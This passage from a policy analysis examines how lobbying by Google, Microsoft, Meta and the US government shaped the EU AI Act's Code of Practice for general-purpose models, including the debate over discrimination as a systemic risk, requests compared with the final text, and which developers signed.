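Recital 110 is the strongest part of this reply. A recital cannot override an article, but it is evidence of what lawmakers meant, and they would hardly have given bias as an example of a systemic risk if they thought it could never be one. The recital is weaker support for requiring every model to be assessed for discrimination, because a possible systemic risk may not arise in every model.

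CDT also responds persuasively to the claim that other laws cover these harms. The Act's rules on high-risk uses apply to finished systems, and the company that builds a recruitment tool usually cannot retrain the model inside it. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a developer that runs neither has no such duty. Data protection law covers privacy, but regulators were still working out how it applies to AI models.

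The open letter also argued that a Code that followed the companies' frameworks would repeat their gaps. The signatories wrote that only one of the frameworks the chairs had cited aimed to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material, and that Meta's and Google's left out bias and discrimination. They also feared that outside evaluators would examine only the risks a company had selected, so nobody would check whether it had left one out.

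Under the third draft, a company had to consider optional risks such as discrimination only if it could reasonably foresee them and they were specific to high-impact capabilities. Article 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, objected to this test. The group's Dinah van der Geest told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies themselves would decide what was foreseeable.

### The letter from Parliament and a walkout

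On 25 March 2025, two weeks after the third draft, lawmakers who had helped negotiate the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, signed first. Corporate Europe Observatory counted eight current and former MEPs among the signatories.

They objected that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary", and wrote that "this was never the intention" of the agreement between Parliament and the member states. In the letter, which Fortune published in full, they called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to narrow an agreed law through a code of practice. They warned that the providers of the most influential models might adopt extreme political positions or help foreign governments interfere in elections. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased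 in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reported that they asked Virkkunen to reject the Code "if necessary".

The point about democracy was partly overstated, because companies still had to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. The negotiators' memories of their intentions are also limited evidence of what the Act means, especially since the final talks left no public record. Their constitutional objection was stronger, because the chairs and the AI Office could explain the Act but could not amend it. If the Act does require companies to assess discrimination, no code could release them from that duty.

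Benifei told Fortune that pressure from the United States might have contributed to the change. Benifei met the AI Office's experts on the day of the letter and afterwards expected the chairs to reconsider. Marietje Schaake, who chaired the group on companies' internal governance, responded for the drafters. Schaake noted the letter's strong wording on the scope of the law and its suggestions for the text, and promised further talks with all participants, but did not defend the shorter list.

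The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders raised concerns about deepfakes, propaganda and models that routinely produce false information, then withdrew from the drafting. Other groups stayed because they feared the Code would become even weaker without them. One representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that groups which stayed let the drafters "rubber stamp" the result, but that leaving might mean losing the few protections they still had.

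### The final two-part list

The final text has no list of optional risks. Besides assessing the four specified risks, every company must search for others across the five types of harm in the Act's definition, which include harm to fundamental rights. The examples to consider include discrimination, privacy and child sexual abuse material.

According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the company first compiles a list of possible risks from the five types. It then checks each risk against the rest of the Act's definition, including the link to high-impact capabilities. It also considers features that make a risk more likely to count as systemic. Besides speed and irreversibility, these include whether the risk grows with a model's capabilities or reach, whether one harm would set off others, and whether a few people could cause a lot of damage.

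Northmere would have to put discrimination on its initial list for Tern. If Tern and the older model both wrongly rejected 5% of qualified minority applicants, Northmere could conclude that the risk was not specific to advanced capabilities and stop assessing it. If Tern instead rejected 15%, that conclusion would be much harder to defend. Once Northmere accepted that discrimination was a systemic risk, it would have to follow almost the whole procedure, including outside evaluation before release unless an exemption applied.

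Commentators disagreed about how much this changed. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a paper for the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, Torchio and Goodger (2025) welcomed the final text because it no longer distinguished between systemic risks. Hacker and colleagues still saw a gap because only one of the four specified risks, manipulation, deals with fundamental rights, and only to a limited extent. They doubted that companies and the AI Office would consider discrimination in practice.

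Hacker and colleagues were more accurate, because a company must treat CBRN as a systemic risk whatever it thinks of its own model, but can decide that discrimination is not one. Torchio and Goodger were right that the two parts of the list lead to similar duties once a company has identified a risk as systemic. They also noted that companies must document their search for risks, which gives the AI Office a record to challenge if a company dismisses discrimination without a good reason.

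The final text therefore restored only part of what the third draft had removed. The December 2024 draft required companies to treat large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk. Under the final text, they must again look for discrimination, but they can decide that it is not a systemic risk. The final duty to consider privacy and child sexual abuse material, which were never on the mandatory list, is at least as strong as the one in the December draft.

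The case-by-case search is also easier to reconcile with the Act than either earlier version, because it takes account of the examples in recital 110 and still requires a risk to be specific to advanced capabilities. Its weakness is that the company makes the first judgement on a question that legal scholars answer in three different ways.

### Safety priorities and fundamental rights

During the drafting, people disagreed strongly about whether to concentrate on extreme risks or give equal attention to harms that people already suffer. Hacker and colleagues described the outcome as a compromise, but found that the four specified risks were "largely, though not exclusively" those of traditional AI safety. Safety researchers held at least five of the nine seats on the safety side, so it is reasonable to ask whether their priorities crowded out fundamental rights.

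The timing counts against this explanation, because the same chairs had included discrimination in the first two drafts. Their professional interests did not change between December and March, but in those months they received a new round of comments, including from companies that wanted a shorter list. Google's entry in the German lobby register, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025), shows that the company sent papers on the Code to three German federal ministries between 15 January and 25 February.

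Some AI safety organisations also opposed the change, including The Future Society and Pour Demain, which took part in the drafting and signed the open letter against it. The signatories attributed the change to "huge pressure" on the chairs to win as many corporate signatures as possible, rather than to a preference for focusing on catastrophic risks. They also quoted the *International AI Safety Report* as evidence that biased outputs and sexual abuse material, which the chairs had just made optional to assess, were already well-established harms. Yoshua Bengio chaired that report and was also one of the Code's chairs.

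The Act's wording also constrained the chairs. The reading that Hacker and colleagues found most convincing would have made it difficult to require every company to treat discrimination as a systemic risk. This may have been one of the legal constraints that the chairs mentioned but did not name in their July statement.

Safety researchers may still have influenced the list indirectly. The frameworks the chairs used as a model mostly dealt with catastrophic risks, which safety researchers had spent years urging companies to take seriously. By 2025 companies had methods and staff for assessing biological and cyber risks, but far fewer for assessing discrimination across thousands of products. A list based on existing practice would favour the risks that safety researchers had worked on, even if none of the chairs wanted to exclude the others.

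The chairs may also have accepted a shorter list of mandatory risks in exchange for stricter duties. The March draft that made assessing discrimination optional also made outside assessment the default, so each additional mandatory risk would have cost companies more. This exchange would have suited anyone who cared most about testing for catastrophic risks, but the chairs did not connect the two changes in their published explanations.

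## Lobby papers, interviews and the letter from Washington

The request by Google and Microsoft about discrimination was a small part of the lobbying. Technology companies sent papers to national ministries, met the Commission privately and had their own workshops with the chairs. From February 2025, the US government also put pressure on the EU. Much of this happened out of public view, and the chairs signed a declaration that forbids them to disclose details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval. The evidence comes mainly from an investigation by two campaign groups, lobby papers that companies must disclose under German law, and press reports of a letter the US government sent in April 2025.

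### Who could speak to the chairs

Corporate Europe Observatory and its partner LobbyControl published their investigation on 30 April 2025, a month after comments on the third draft had closed. They interviewed people who took part in the drafting, some of whom asked to remain anonymous, and analysed lobby papers, including the confidential ones from Google and Microsoft. Both groups are campaigners, and they chose which interviews and papers to use. Their account of the procedure is probably still reliable, because hundreds of participants could have contradicted it. Their conclusion that companies successfully lobbied for a much weaker Code is harder to establish.

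The groups' main complaint concerned workshops that the AI Office reserved for model providers, where the companies could discuss the drafts directly with the chairs. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the organisations on the reported invitation list. The list also included European developers such as Mistral and Finland's Silo AI. According to the groups' sources, other participants never received the minutes that the organisers had promised.

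The other participants, about 350 organisations, had to rely on the working groups and the crowded plenaries. They submitted questions in advance through an online polling tool and voted for each other's questions, and the AI Office normally took the ten most popular. Some sources said the office occasionally sidestepped controversial ones. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 said participants could not unmute themselves or write in a chat during the meetings, so they could respond to other speakers only with emojis.

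Participants also had difficulty finding allies because they had no full list of who was taking part. Nicole Pfister Fetz, the secretary general of the European Writers' Council, wrote down the names on the screen and looked people up afterwards. Some deadlines for requesting a speaking slot passed before the organisers had shared the document under discussion. The council complained privately to Commission vice-president Virkkunen about a "rushed procedure". When the investigation appeared, the council repeated its criticism publicly in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025).

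Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Van der Geest said the organisers told them there to expect only minor changes. But between March and July the chairs rewrote the list of risks, widened the exemption for similar models and dropped the promise not to retaliate against staff. Groups that expected only minor changes had little reason to fight over those provisions.

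Google saw the opposite imbalance, complaining in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. They did outnumber developers. If fifteen companies made up nearly half of those invited to the workshops, a little over 30 were invited, or about 8% of the nearly 400 organisations that the AI Office had approved. But participants did not vote on the text, so their number mattered less than their chance to explain an objection at length to the people writing it.

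Article 56 provided a legal reason for treating developers differently, because it gives them a part in drawing up a code and everyone else only a supporting role. Providers are also the only ones who can sign the Code, and they know their own models best. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain described the arrangement as a possible compromise, since the Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society.

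The chairs could also meet separately with any participant who asked, which gave small research groups a way to reach them. But using this route took staff, and many civil society organisations relied on one or two people to follow the whole process. One source at a non-profit said that large technology companies had more policy staff than all of these organisations combined.

Separate workshops for developers were therefore defensible, but withholding the minutes was much less defensible. Without the minutes, an organisation that would have disputed a company's claim about cost or technical feasibility could not know that the company had made it.

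### The consultancies and the Ombudsman

The AI Office hired the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, to support the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory found that all three had ties to companies that would have to follow the Code.

- Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its AI assistant, Copilot. It gave Wavestone a partner award at the end of 2024, when the consultancy was already working on the Code.
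- Accenture, which bought Intellera in April 2024, described itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others.
- CEPS counted Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, who pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year.

Insiders described mostly administrative work, such as preparing meetings, collecting questions and handling communications. But the consultants also reviewed or summarised written submissions for the drafters, which could have let them influence the text. After the first draft, the chairs had to get through about 17 submissions a day, so they probably relied on summaries for some of them. A summary can omit or understate an objection, though the investigation produced no example of this.

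EU financial rules require the Commission to reject a contractor if a conflicting interest could affect its independence. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the two groups consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest and that the Commission has wide discretion. He considered the arrangement legal but possibly problematic from a democratic point of view. Wavestone would not say what tasks it had carried out, and the Commission and the other two organisations did not reply to the groups before publication.

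On 4 June 2025 the groups complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). In a similar case in 2020, the previous Ombudsman found that the Commission should have examined conflicts of interest more closely before it hired BlackRock, an asset manager, to study rules for banks. The Ombudsman can criticise the Commission and recommend changes but cannot cancel a contract. The Commission published the Code five weeks after the complaint, so the complaint could have more effect on the next code of practice than on this one.

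### Access to the text in the last weeks

The most serious allegation about access concerns the four months between the third draft and the final text. On 30 June 2025, ten days before the final text was published, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and "exclusive access to the latest version of the text".

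Paul Nemitz had retired that year as a principal adviser at the Commission, and Amin Oueslati worked at The Future Society, which had taken part in the drafting. Both were well placed to hear about such meetings, but they did not name the companies or describe their requests. Oueslati also wrote *Regulating AI Agents* with two others, which found that industry had significantly shaped the Code, so the two publications are not independent.

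The allegation is plausible because the Commission needed to know whether developers would sign. Within three weeks of publication, the AI Office and the AI Board had approved the Code and most of the large developers had committed to it. That timetable would have been risky if nobody had asked the companies beforehand what they could accept.

Nemitz and Oueslati argued that the Commission had made itself vulnerable by judging the Code's success by whether large companies signed it, which let those companies weaken the text by threatening not to sign. They thought the Commission was underestimating its own position, because it could give the Code general validity without the companies' consent, perhaps in a stricter version, and make it the official yardstick for everyone. This was legally possible at the time, though the legal instrument they had in mind has since been removed from the AI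 Act. Using it would have meant imposing a text on companies whose government was already threatening the EU over its digital rules.

### The US government

In February 2025, at an international AI summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned that EU regulation could "kill" the technology. Later that month, the Trump administration threatened tariffs against governments that tax or fine large US technology companies. The AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models, so the threat could eventually extend to the Act.

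The Commission was already moving towards lighter regulation for its own reasons, so some pressure for a shorter Code would have existed without any intervention from Washington. At the same summit Virkkunen promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden", a week after criticism from Meta and Google. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), connected the Code's difficult political position to the Commission's wider effort to cut red tape and close the gap with competitors, following recommendations by the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi.

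In April the US Mission to the EU sent a letter about the Code to the Commission and to several European governments, whose representatives on the AI Board would have to assess the finished Code. *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025) made the letter public on 25 April. A Commission spokesman confirmed to Bloomberg's Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli that it had arrived.

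According to both reports, the Mission opposed adopting the Code in its current form. Agence Europe wrote in *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* that the US government insisted on withdrawing the Code, but this is probably an exaggeration, since Agence Europe was relying on Bloomberg's report. Corporate Europe Observatory, summarising the same Bloomberg report, wrote that the Mission also urged the Commission to pause implementation of the AI Act.

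The Mission's arguments resembled those of the companies. It called the Code "excessively burdensome", while Google had complained in February of an "unnecessary compliance burden". Haeck (2025) reported in POLITICO that the letter echoed many concerns others had already raised. Corporate Europe Observatory went further and wrote that large technology companies had "weaponised" the US government. The timing is consistent with that claim, since the companies had made their case by February and the letter followed in April. But complaints about burdens are so common in lobbying that the resemblance does not show whether the companies helped write the letter. The press reports quote only a few words of it and mention no clause that could be compared with a company's paper. The administration had also attacked European technology rules before the third draft existed.

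A week after news of the letter broke, the Commission missed the legal deadline of 2 May for the finished Code. Haeck linked the delay to heavy lobbying by the US government. An EU official told Euronews (2025) that it was due to requests to extend the consultations. Both may be right, since the official did not say who had made the requests. In any case, the work was already behind schedule. The third draft had appeared nearly a month late, and after comments on it closed on 30 March, the chairs had less than five weeks to produce the final text.

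### Calls for a pause

Some companies then asked the EU to postpone the rules themselves, which would have made the wording of the Code less urgent. In May and June 2025 Meta sent a two-page paper to two German ministries and to members of the German parliament. The parliament's lobbying register summarises Meta's aims as a pause in implementing the AI Act, a longer enforcement timetable and a better fit with EU copyright and platform law (Lobbyregister, *Änderungen des EU KI-Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Kohärenz mit bestehenden EU-Rechtsvorschriften*, 2026).

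In July the chief executives of large European companies asked for a two-year pause in a petition called "Stop the Clock". It had the support of 40 large businesses, according to Jackson (2025), in *Europe’s General-Purpose AI Rulebook*. They included the chip-making equipment manufacturer ASML and the aircraft manufacturer Airbus (RTTNews, *Meta Rejects EU AI Code, Calling It Regulatory Overreach*, 2025). Neither company is known for training advanced general-purpose models, so their interest in the Act differed from Meta's. They use AI in their products and operations, and many of the obligations that worried such companies were in other parts of the Act. But Meta cited the petition to support its position on the Code, which made opposition to the rules look less purely American.

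The Commission refused to pause after the executives' petition, and at the end of July it was still resisting pressure from industry and the United States, according to Gulf Today's *Google joins EU code for powerful AI models rebuffed by Meta* (2025). The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August as planned. The campaign for delay had more success with the Act's rules on high-risk systems, which the 2026 amendment postponed.

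The EU and the United States reached a trade deal on 27 July 2025 that set a 15% tariff on most European exports. In a joint statement that August, they promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" but did not mention the AI Act. The Commission had published the Code 17 days before the deal, so the deal cannot have changed the text. The negotiations might have influenced it, because they took place during the last months of drafting, when the Commission had an obvious interest in avoiding a new dispute with Washington. However, no published document connects them to a particular clause.

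### Microsoft's requests and the final text

Accounts of meetings and letters show that companies had access and applied pressure, but not whether the pressure worked. One way to find out is to compare what companies asked for with what the chairs wrote. The German lobby register makes this possible because companies must upload the papers they send to federal ministries and members of parliament.

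One of these papers, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, carries no company name, but it is listed in the register entry of Microsoft's German subsidiary, Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025). Microsoft sent the paper to the economics ministry on 10 February 2025, while the chairs were working on the third draft. The same entry identifies Microsoft as the source of *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, the unsigned paper that asked the chairs to make the assessment of harmful manipulation optional. Microsoft sent it to the ministry on 8 April.

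In the February paper, Microsoft objected to reporting every six months on whether a company was following its Framework and whether the Framework was adequate. It argued that this would divert safety engineers to redundant paperwork, and wanted companies to update their reports only when a model's risks changed substantially. The chairs dropped the fixed cycle in March but brought six-monthly updates back in July for a company's most capable models, with exceptions. Microsoft got part of what it wanted, because a company can skip the update if it hasn't changed the model. But a company that keeps making small changes to its most capable model cannot avoid reporting by arguing that none of them affected the risk much.

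Microsoft also objected to giving outside evaluators "non-restrictive" access to models on request, along with enough time, engineering support and computing power. It wrote that the usual practice was to give selected testers access under strict conditions, and suggested that the Code recognise other approaches, such as bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The chairs did not accept this, and the final text keeps free access for evaluators, including to the model version with the fewest safeguards. But the company selects the evaluators, so it does not have to give access to everyone who asks.

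### Twelve requests compared

The table adds ten requests to these two. Google's requests come from the confidential paper on discrimination and from *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a two-page paper on the second draft that the company sent to the German finance ministry on 17 February 2025. The table omits requests about copyright and the documentation that all developers must keep, because they do not concern the Safety and Security chapter.

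| Request | Made by | Final position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reports at fixed six-month intervals | Google, Microsoft | Six-monthly updates for the most capable models, with exceptions | Partly granted |
| No broad access for outside evaluators after release | Microsoft | Free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Refused |
| No prescriptive performance indicators, such as shares of engineering hours | Google, Microsoft | No performance indicators | Granted |
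| Less prescriptive security rules | Microsoft | Minimum group of attackers to resist, but companies may substitute equivalent measures | Partly granted |
| Outside assessment before release not to be mandatory | Google, Microsoft | Required for each systemic risk, with two exemptions | Refused |
| Harmful manipulation off the mandatory list | Microsoft | Still one of the four specified risks | Refused |
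| Discrimination off the mandatory list | Google, Microsoft | Companies must consider it but may decide that it is not systemic | Partly granted |
| No separate adequacy assessment for each model | Microsoft | Reviews of the Framework instead | Granted |
| Only confirmed serious incidents to be reported | Microsoft | No duty to report near-misses, but a reasonable suspicion starts the deadline | Partly granted |
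| Less information for the public | Google | Summaries only, and only where necessary | Granted |
| No assessment of how customers use a model in their own systems | Microsoft | Tests must reflect the use the company expects | Refused |
| A pause in implementing the Act | Meta; the US Mission, according to press reports | Duties for general-purpose models began on schedule | Refused |

The chairs and the Commission granted three of the twelve requests, partly granted four and refused five. The count depends on how one divides the requests. Treating Microsoft's objections to outside evaluators as one request instead of two would reduce the refusals to four. The count also gives a minor reporting rule the same weight as the duty to bring in outside testers.

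The US Mission's main demand does not fit into the table. The Commission did not adopt the Code in its April form, but the chairs had always intended to revise the third draft, so the changes do not show whether the letter had any influence.

The dispute over outside assessment before release is the best evidence that companies could lose on something they cared about. In February Google opposed mandatory assessment by third parties. It also criticised compulsory outside assessments at "every development step" in *AI Act Code of Practice*, a one-page German paper for members of the Bundestag. This was an exaggeration, since the second draft left large developers ways to avoid outside assessment altogether. In March the chairs made outside assessment the default despite Google's opposition.

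Microsoft tried again in April, arguing that the Act lets companies choose between internal and external testing, that qualified assessors were scarce, and that the standards for judging them were immature. It proposed that the Code merely encourage outside assessment, and only when a model posed additional risks, the company lacked in-house expertise, and qualified assessors were available. The conditions on risk and availability resemble the two exemptions in the final text, but the chairs had included versions of both before Microsoft wrote. The chairs refused to add an exemption for companies with in-house expertise, which would have covered nearly every large developer.

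The requests that were granted mostly concern paperwork and public disclosure. Microsoft objected to separate adequacy assessments on practical grounds, because companies would have had to submit detailed forecasts and plans four weeks after notifying the Commission of a model, when many would not yet have finished training it. The chairs could have accepted this argument on its merits. The reduction in published information is more significant, because it affects people who took no part in the drafting. Google wanted disclosure only where it was necessary for an explicit purpose in the Act, and the final text limits publication in much the same way.

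The performance indicators show how hard it is to attribute a change to lobbying, even when it matches a company's request exactly. Google wrote in February that the indicators would create "perverse incentives", and in March the chairs removed them for almost the same reason. But the chairs described the problem as "specification gaming", a term from AI safety research. Several of the chairs had worked in that field and may have recognised the problem without a company pointing it out.

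The wording matches more closely on copyright. In February, Google asked for the duty to check the legal status of datasets to be limited to "reasonable efforts", and in the third draft companies had to "make reasonable efforts" to obtain information about datasets from third parties. The phrase is common in legal writing, so the chairs may not have taken it from Google, but they changed the same duty in the same direction a few weeks after Google's request. A source at an AI governance non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had resisted outside evaluation and safeguards, but that this was "nothing compared to" their resistance on copyright. If so, the safety provisions may have survived partly because companies were putting more of their effort into the copyright chapter.

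Industry groups also thought the final text was better, though they still had complaints. The German digital association Bitkom (2025) called it simpler than the first drafts and closer to the wording of the Act. The Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft among others, welcomed better protection of trade secrets but still asked for more time, according to Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Google said that the final version "comes closer" to supporting Europe's economic goals, as quoted in Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*. These reactions are consistent with a text that partly accommodated the companies, but also with one that changed for other reasons, such as legal advice to stay closer to the Act.

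### What the papers leave out

Corporate Europe Observatory published what it obtained and considered important. The German Lobbyregister is less selective, but it covers only papers sent to German federal bodies. Google's entry lists six papers between October 2024 and February 2025, including a 102-page paper sent to the economics ministry in January. Even counting only these papers, the short summaries compared above are a small part of what the company wrote. The register includes neither the more than 1,100 submissions on the drafts nor what companies told the chairs in the provider workshops.

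A company may also ask for more than it expects to get. If Microsoft's real aim was to keep the exemptions from outside assessment, asking the chairs to make all such assessment voluntary could have been a sensible way to defend those exemptions, and the table would record a success as a refusal. The table also cannot include duties that the chairs never proposed because they expected developers to reject them.

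The papers cannot explain some changes, such as the loss of the promise not to retaliate against staff who report risks. Microsoft did not ask for its removal in either of the two papers discussed here, and Google did not mention it in its summary or in its one-page version for members of parliament. If Campos was right to suspect pressure from a large company, that company made its request somewhere else, probably between March and July, when, according to Nemitz and Oueslati, almost nobody except a few US companies could read the text.

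## Which developers signed, and on what terms

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. It listed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, separately, because xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Neither Meta nor any Chinese developer was on the list.

Kroet reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* that the Commission announced 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, the day before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. In April 2026 the Commission listed 28, plus xAI. By 1 August 2026, eight of the 28 were no longer listed: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. AI Studio Delta had joined the list.

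The Commission's page gives no reason for the change. The eight may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have removed firms that turned out not to have a general-purpose model, since companies that only plan to develop one can sign too. None of the eight is a well-known model developer, and every large company on the April list was still there in September, so the change makes little difference to the reach of the safety provisions.

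### Which signatories the safety chapter covers

The Commission's list does not show whose models carry systemic risk. The table sorts the names by the available evidence.

| Position | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code; the chairs named one of their models as an example of those the safety chapter covers | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Signed the whole Code; probably develop models with systemic risk | Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral |
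| Signed only the Safety and Security chapter | xAI |
| Signed the Code; no clear sign of a model with systemic risk | AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER |
| Not on the list | Meta, Apple, and all Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba |

The second row is the least certain. Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral all train large models, and The Star named Mistral among the developers affected by the new rules, but none of this proves that a particular model has passed the threshold. Signing does not prove it either, because under the European Commission's guidance a company with no such model and no plans for one may still sign the safety chapter, as long as it specifies which of its models it will apply the measures to.

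About seven of the signatures matter for the safety provisions, which is within the range of 5 to 15 providers the chairs had in mind when they wrote the chapter. Apple and Meta were both reportedly invited to the developers' workshops with the chairs, but neither signed.

The technology news site TechInformed noted that Chinese developers were already missing from the first list of signatories in August 2025, although the Act also applies to Chinese developers that place models on the EU market.

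### What a signature commits a company to

Someone with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive, signs a form and sends it to the AI Office. Companies can sign at any time, although the Commission asked those with existing models to sign before 1 August 2025. After a company signs, the Commission mainly monitors whether it follows the Code, but accepts that some measures, such as those on cybersecurity, may take time.

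Signing the 2025 text does not commit a company to later versions of the Code, including stricter ones. If the Code changes, the Commission will invite signatories to sign the new version.

Signatories can also join a task force, chaired by the AI Office, that aims to keep the application of the Code consistent. *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were among the companies that had joined by the task force's first meeting in January 2026. The group works on guidance, technical developments and research. Many duties in the safety chapter depend on what counts as "appropriate", and companies in the task force have a chance to influence how the AI Office interprets that word.

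In July 2025 the Commission confirmed that companies could sign some chapters and leave out others, as reported in MLex's *AI model providers told they can opt out*. A company that leaves out a chapter must still meet the duties that chapter covers, but loses the easier way of demonstrating compliance. xAI, for example, must still document its models and have a copyright policy, and has to show the AI Office by other means that these are adequate.

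Suppose an invented developer, Northmere, signed no part of the Code and tested its model, Tern, only with its own staff. The Commission expects companies outside the Code to provide a gap analysis, which would show that Northmere used no external evaluators. Northmere would then have to argue that Article 55 did not require them. It could also expect more questions from the AI Office, including about later changes to Tern.

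Nemitz and Oueslati also predicted that US courts might treat failure to implement the Code as a lack of reasonable care and award punitive damages. That risk would give companies more reason to follow the Code's measures than to sign it, since they could adopt the measures without signing and cite them in court.

### What the signatories said

Mistral was the first leading developer to commit to the code. OpenAI followed on 11 July 2025, one day after the code's publication, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Earlier that year, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had argued that Europe's main problem was a fragmented market and slow adoption of AI rather than regulation, as Nemitz and Oueslati recalled.

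OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* announced that the company would sign the Code if the AI Board approved "the current version". It said that signing reinforced many measures the company already had, including its 2023 Preparedness Framework, the system cards it publishes with major models, and a network of outside testers. Much of the statement promoted OpenAI's plans for data centres and schools in Europe, where the company thought regulation had too often taken "the limelight". OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published a year later, repeated the company's support for the Code.

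Anthropic announced on 21 July that it intended to sign, according to CADE's *Anthropic to sign EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It was the most positive of the large American developers. Anthropic wrote that the Code's mandatory frameworks "build upon Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy", which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. It also asked for flexibility, because it had revised that policy several times in under two years and the industry was still working out how to assess some of the risks in the Code. It wanted the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to play an important role in setting common standards.

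Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would probably sign, and it later did. Nanna-Louise Linde, its vice-president for European government affairs, said it signed to build further trust in its models, but that the AI Act "would benefit from simplification", TechInformed reported.

Google committed on 30 July to every chapter of the Code, according to MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025). In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, the company warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI in Europe. It objected to departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets. The last two objections could apply to the safety chapter, but that chapter does not require the AI Office to approve a model before release, and most of the detail in a Model Report goes only to the regulator. Google may have been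 more worried about how the AI Office would apply the Code than about its wording.

### xAI's partial signature

On 31 July xAI announced that it would sign the safety chapter. It wrote that it "supports AI safety" but called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach (Shah, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*).

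xAI accepted only the safety chapter, although it is by far the longest and most demanding of the three for a developer of advanced models. This supports an earlier claim by a source at an AI governance non-profit, who told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies fought much harder over copyright than over safety. It also suggests that even a company hostile to the rest of the Code could find the safety provisions acceptable.

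xAI may have signed the safety chapter because it expected the chapter to change little, since companies set their own risk tiers and judge for themselves whether a risk is acceptable. Proving compliance with Article 55 without the Code could also be more work than proving compliance with Article 53, which mostly concerns documents. Musk has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for years, so xAI's choice is a poor guide to what other reluctant companies would have accepted.

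SpaceX has since absorbed xAI. The Commission still listed the signature under xAI's name in September 2026, so it apparently still considered the signature valid. If SpaceX is now the provider of xAI's models, the AI Office may want a new signature, because the form binds the provider that signs it.

### Meta's refusal

Meta announced in February 2025, before the third draft appeared, that it would not sign, according to Nemitz and Oueslati. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, confirmed the decision on 18 July, eight days after the final text came out. In a statement quoted in Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, he said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also warned that this over-reach would "throttle" the development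 of frontier models in Europe and hold back European companies that wanted to build on them.

The complaint about scope has some basis. Article 55 requires companies to evaluate their models but does not mention outside evaluators, which the Code normally requires. But a voluntary code can go further than the law's minimum as long as companies are free to comply in another way. Refusing to sign also seems unlikely to reduce legal uncertainty, because Meta then has to persuade the AI Office that its own approach is adequate.

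Meta could have signed only part of the code, as xAI did. MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) noted that the Commission had already said companies could opt out of individual chapters. Meta signed none of them, and its position stayed the same from February to July, although the chairs rewrote much of the text in between. This suggests that Meta objected more to the EU's general approach than to particular clauses.

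In July 2026 Meta signed a different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, and the European Commission lists it among the signatories. The marketing news site PPC Land (2026) explained that the two codes cover different parts of the Act, so a company can accept one and reject the other without contradiction. A company that does not sign the labelling code must also satisfy authorities in different member states, while for general-purpose models it deals mainly with the AI Office. Meta may therefore have had more to gain from signing the labelling code.

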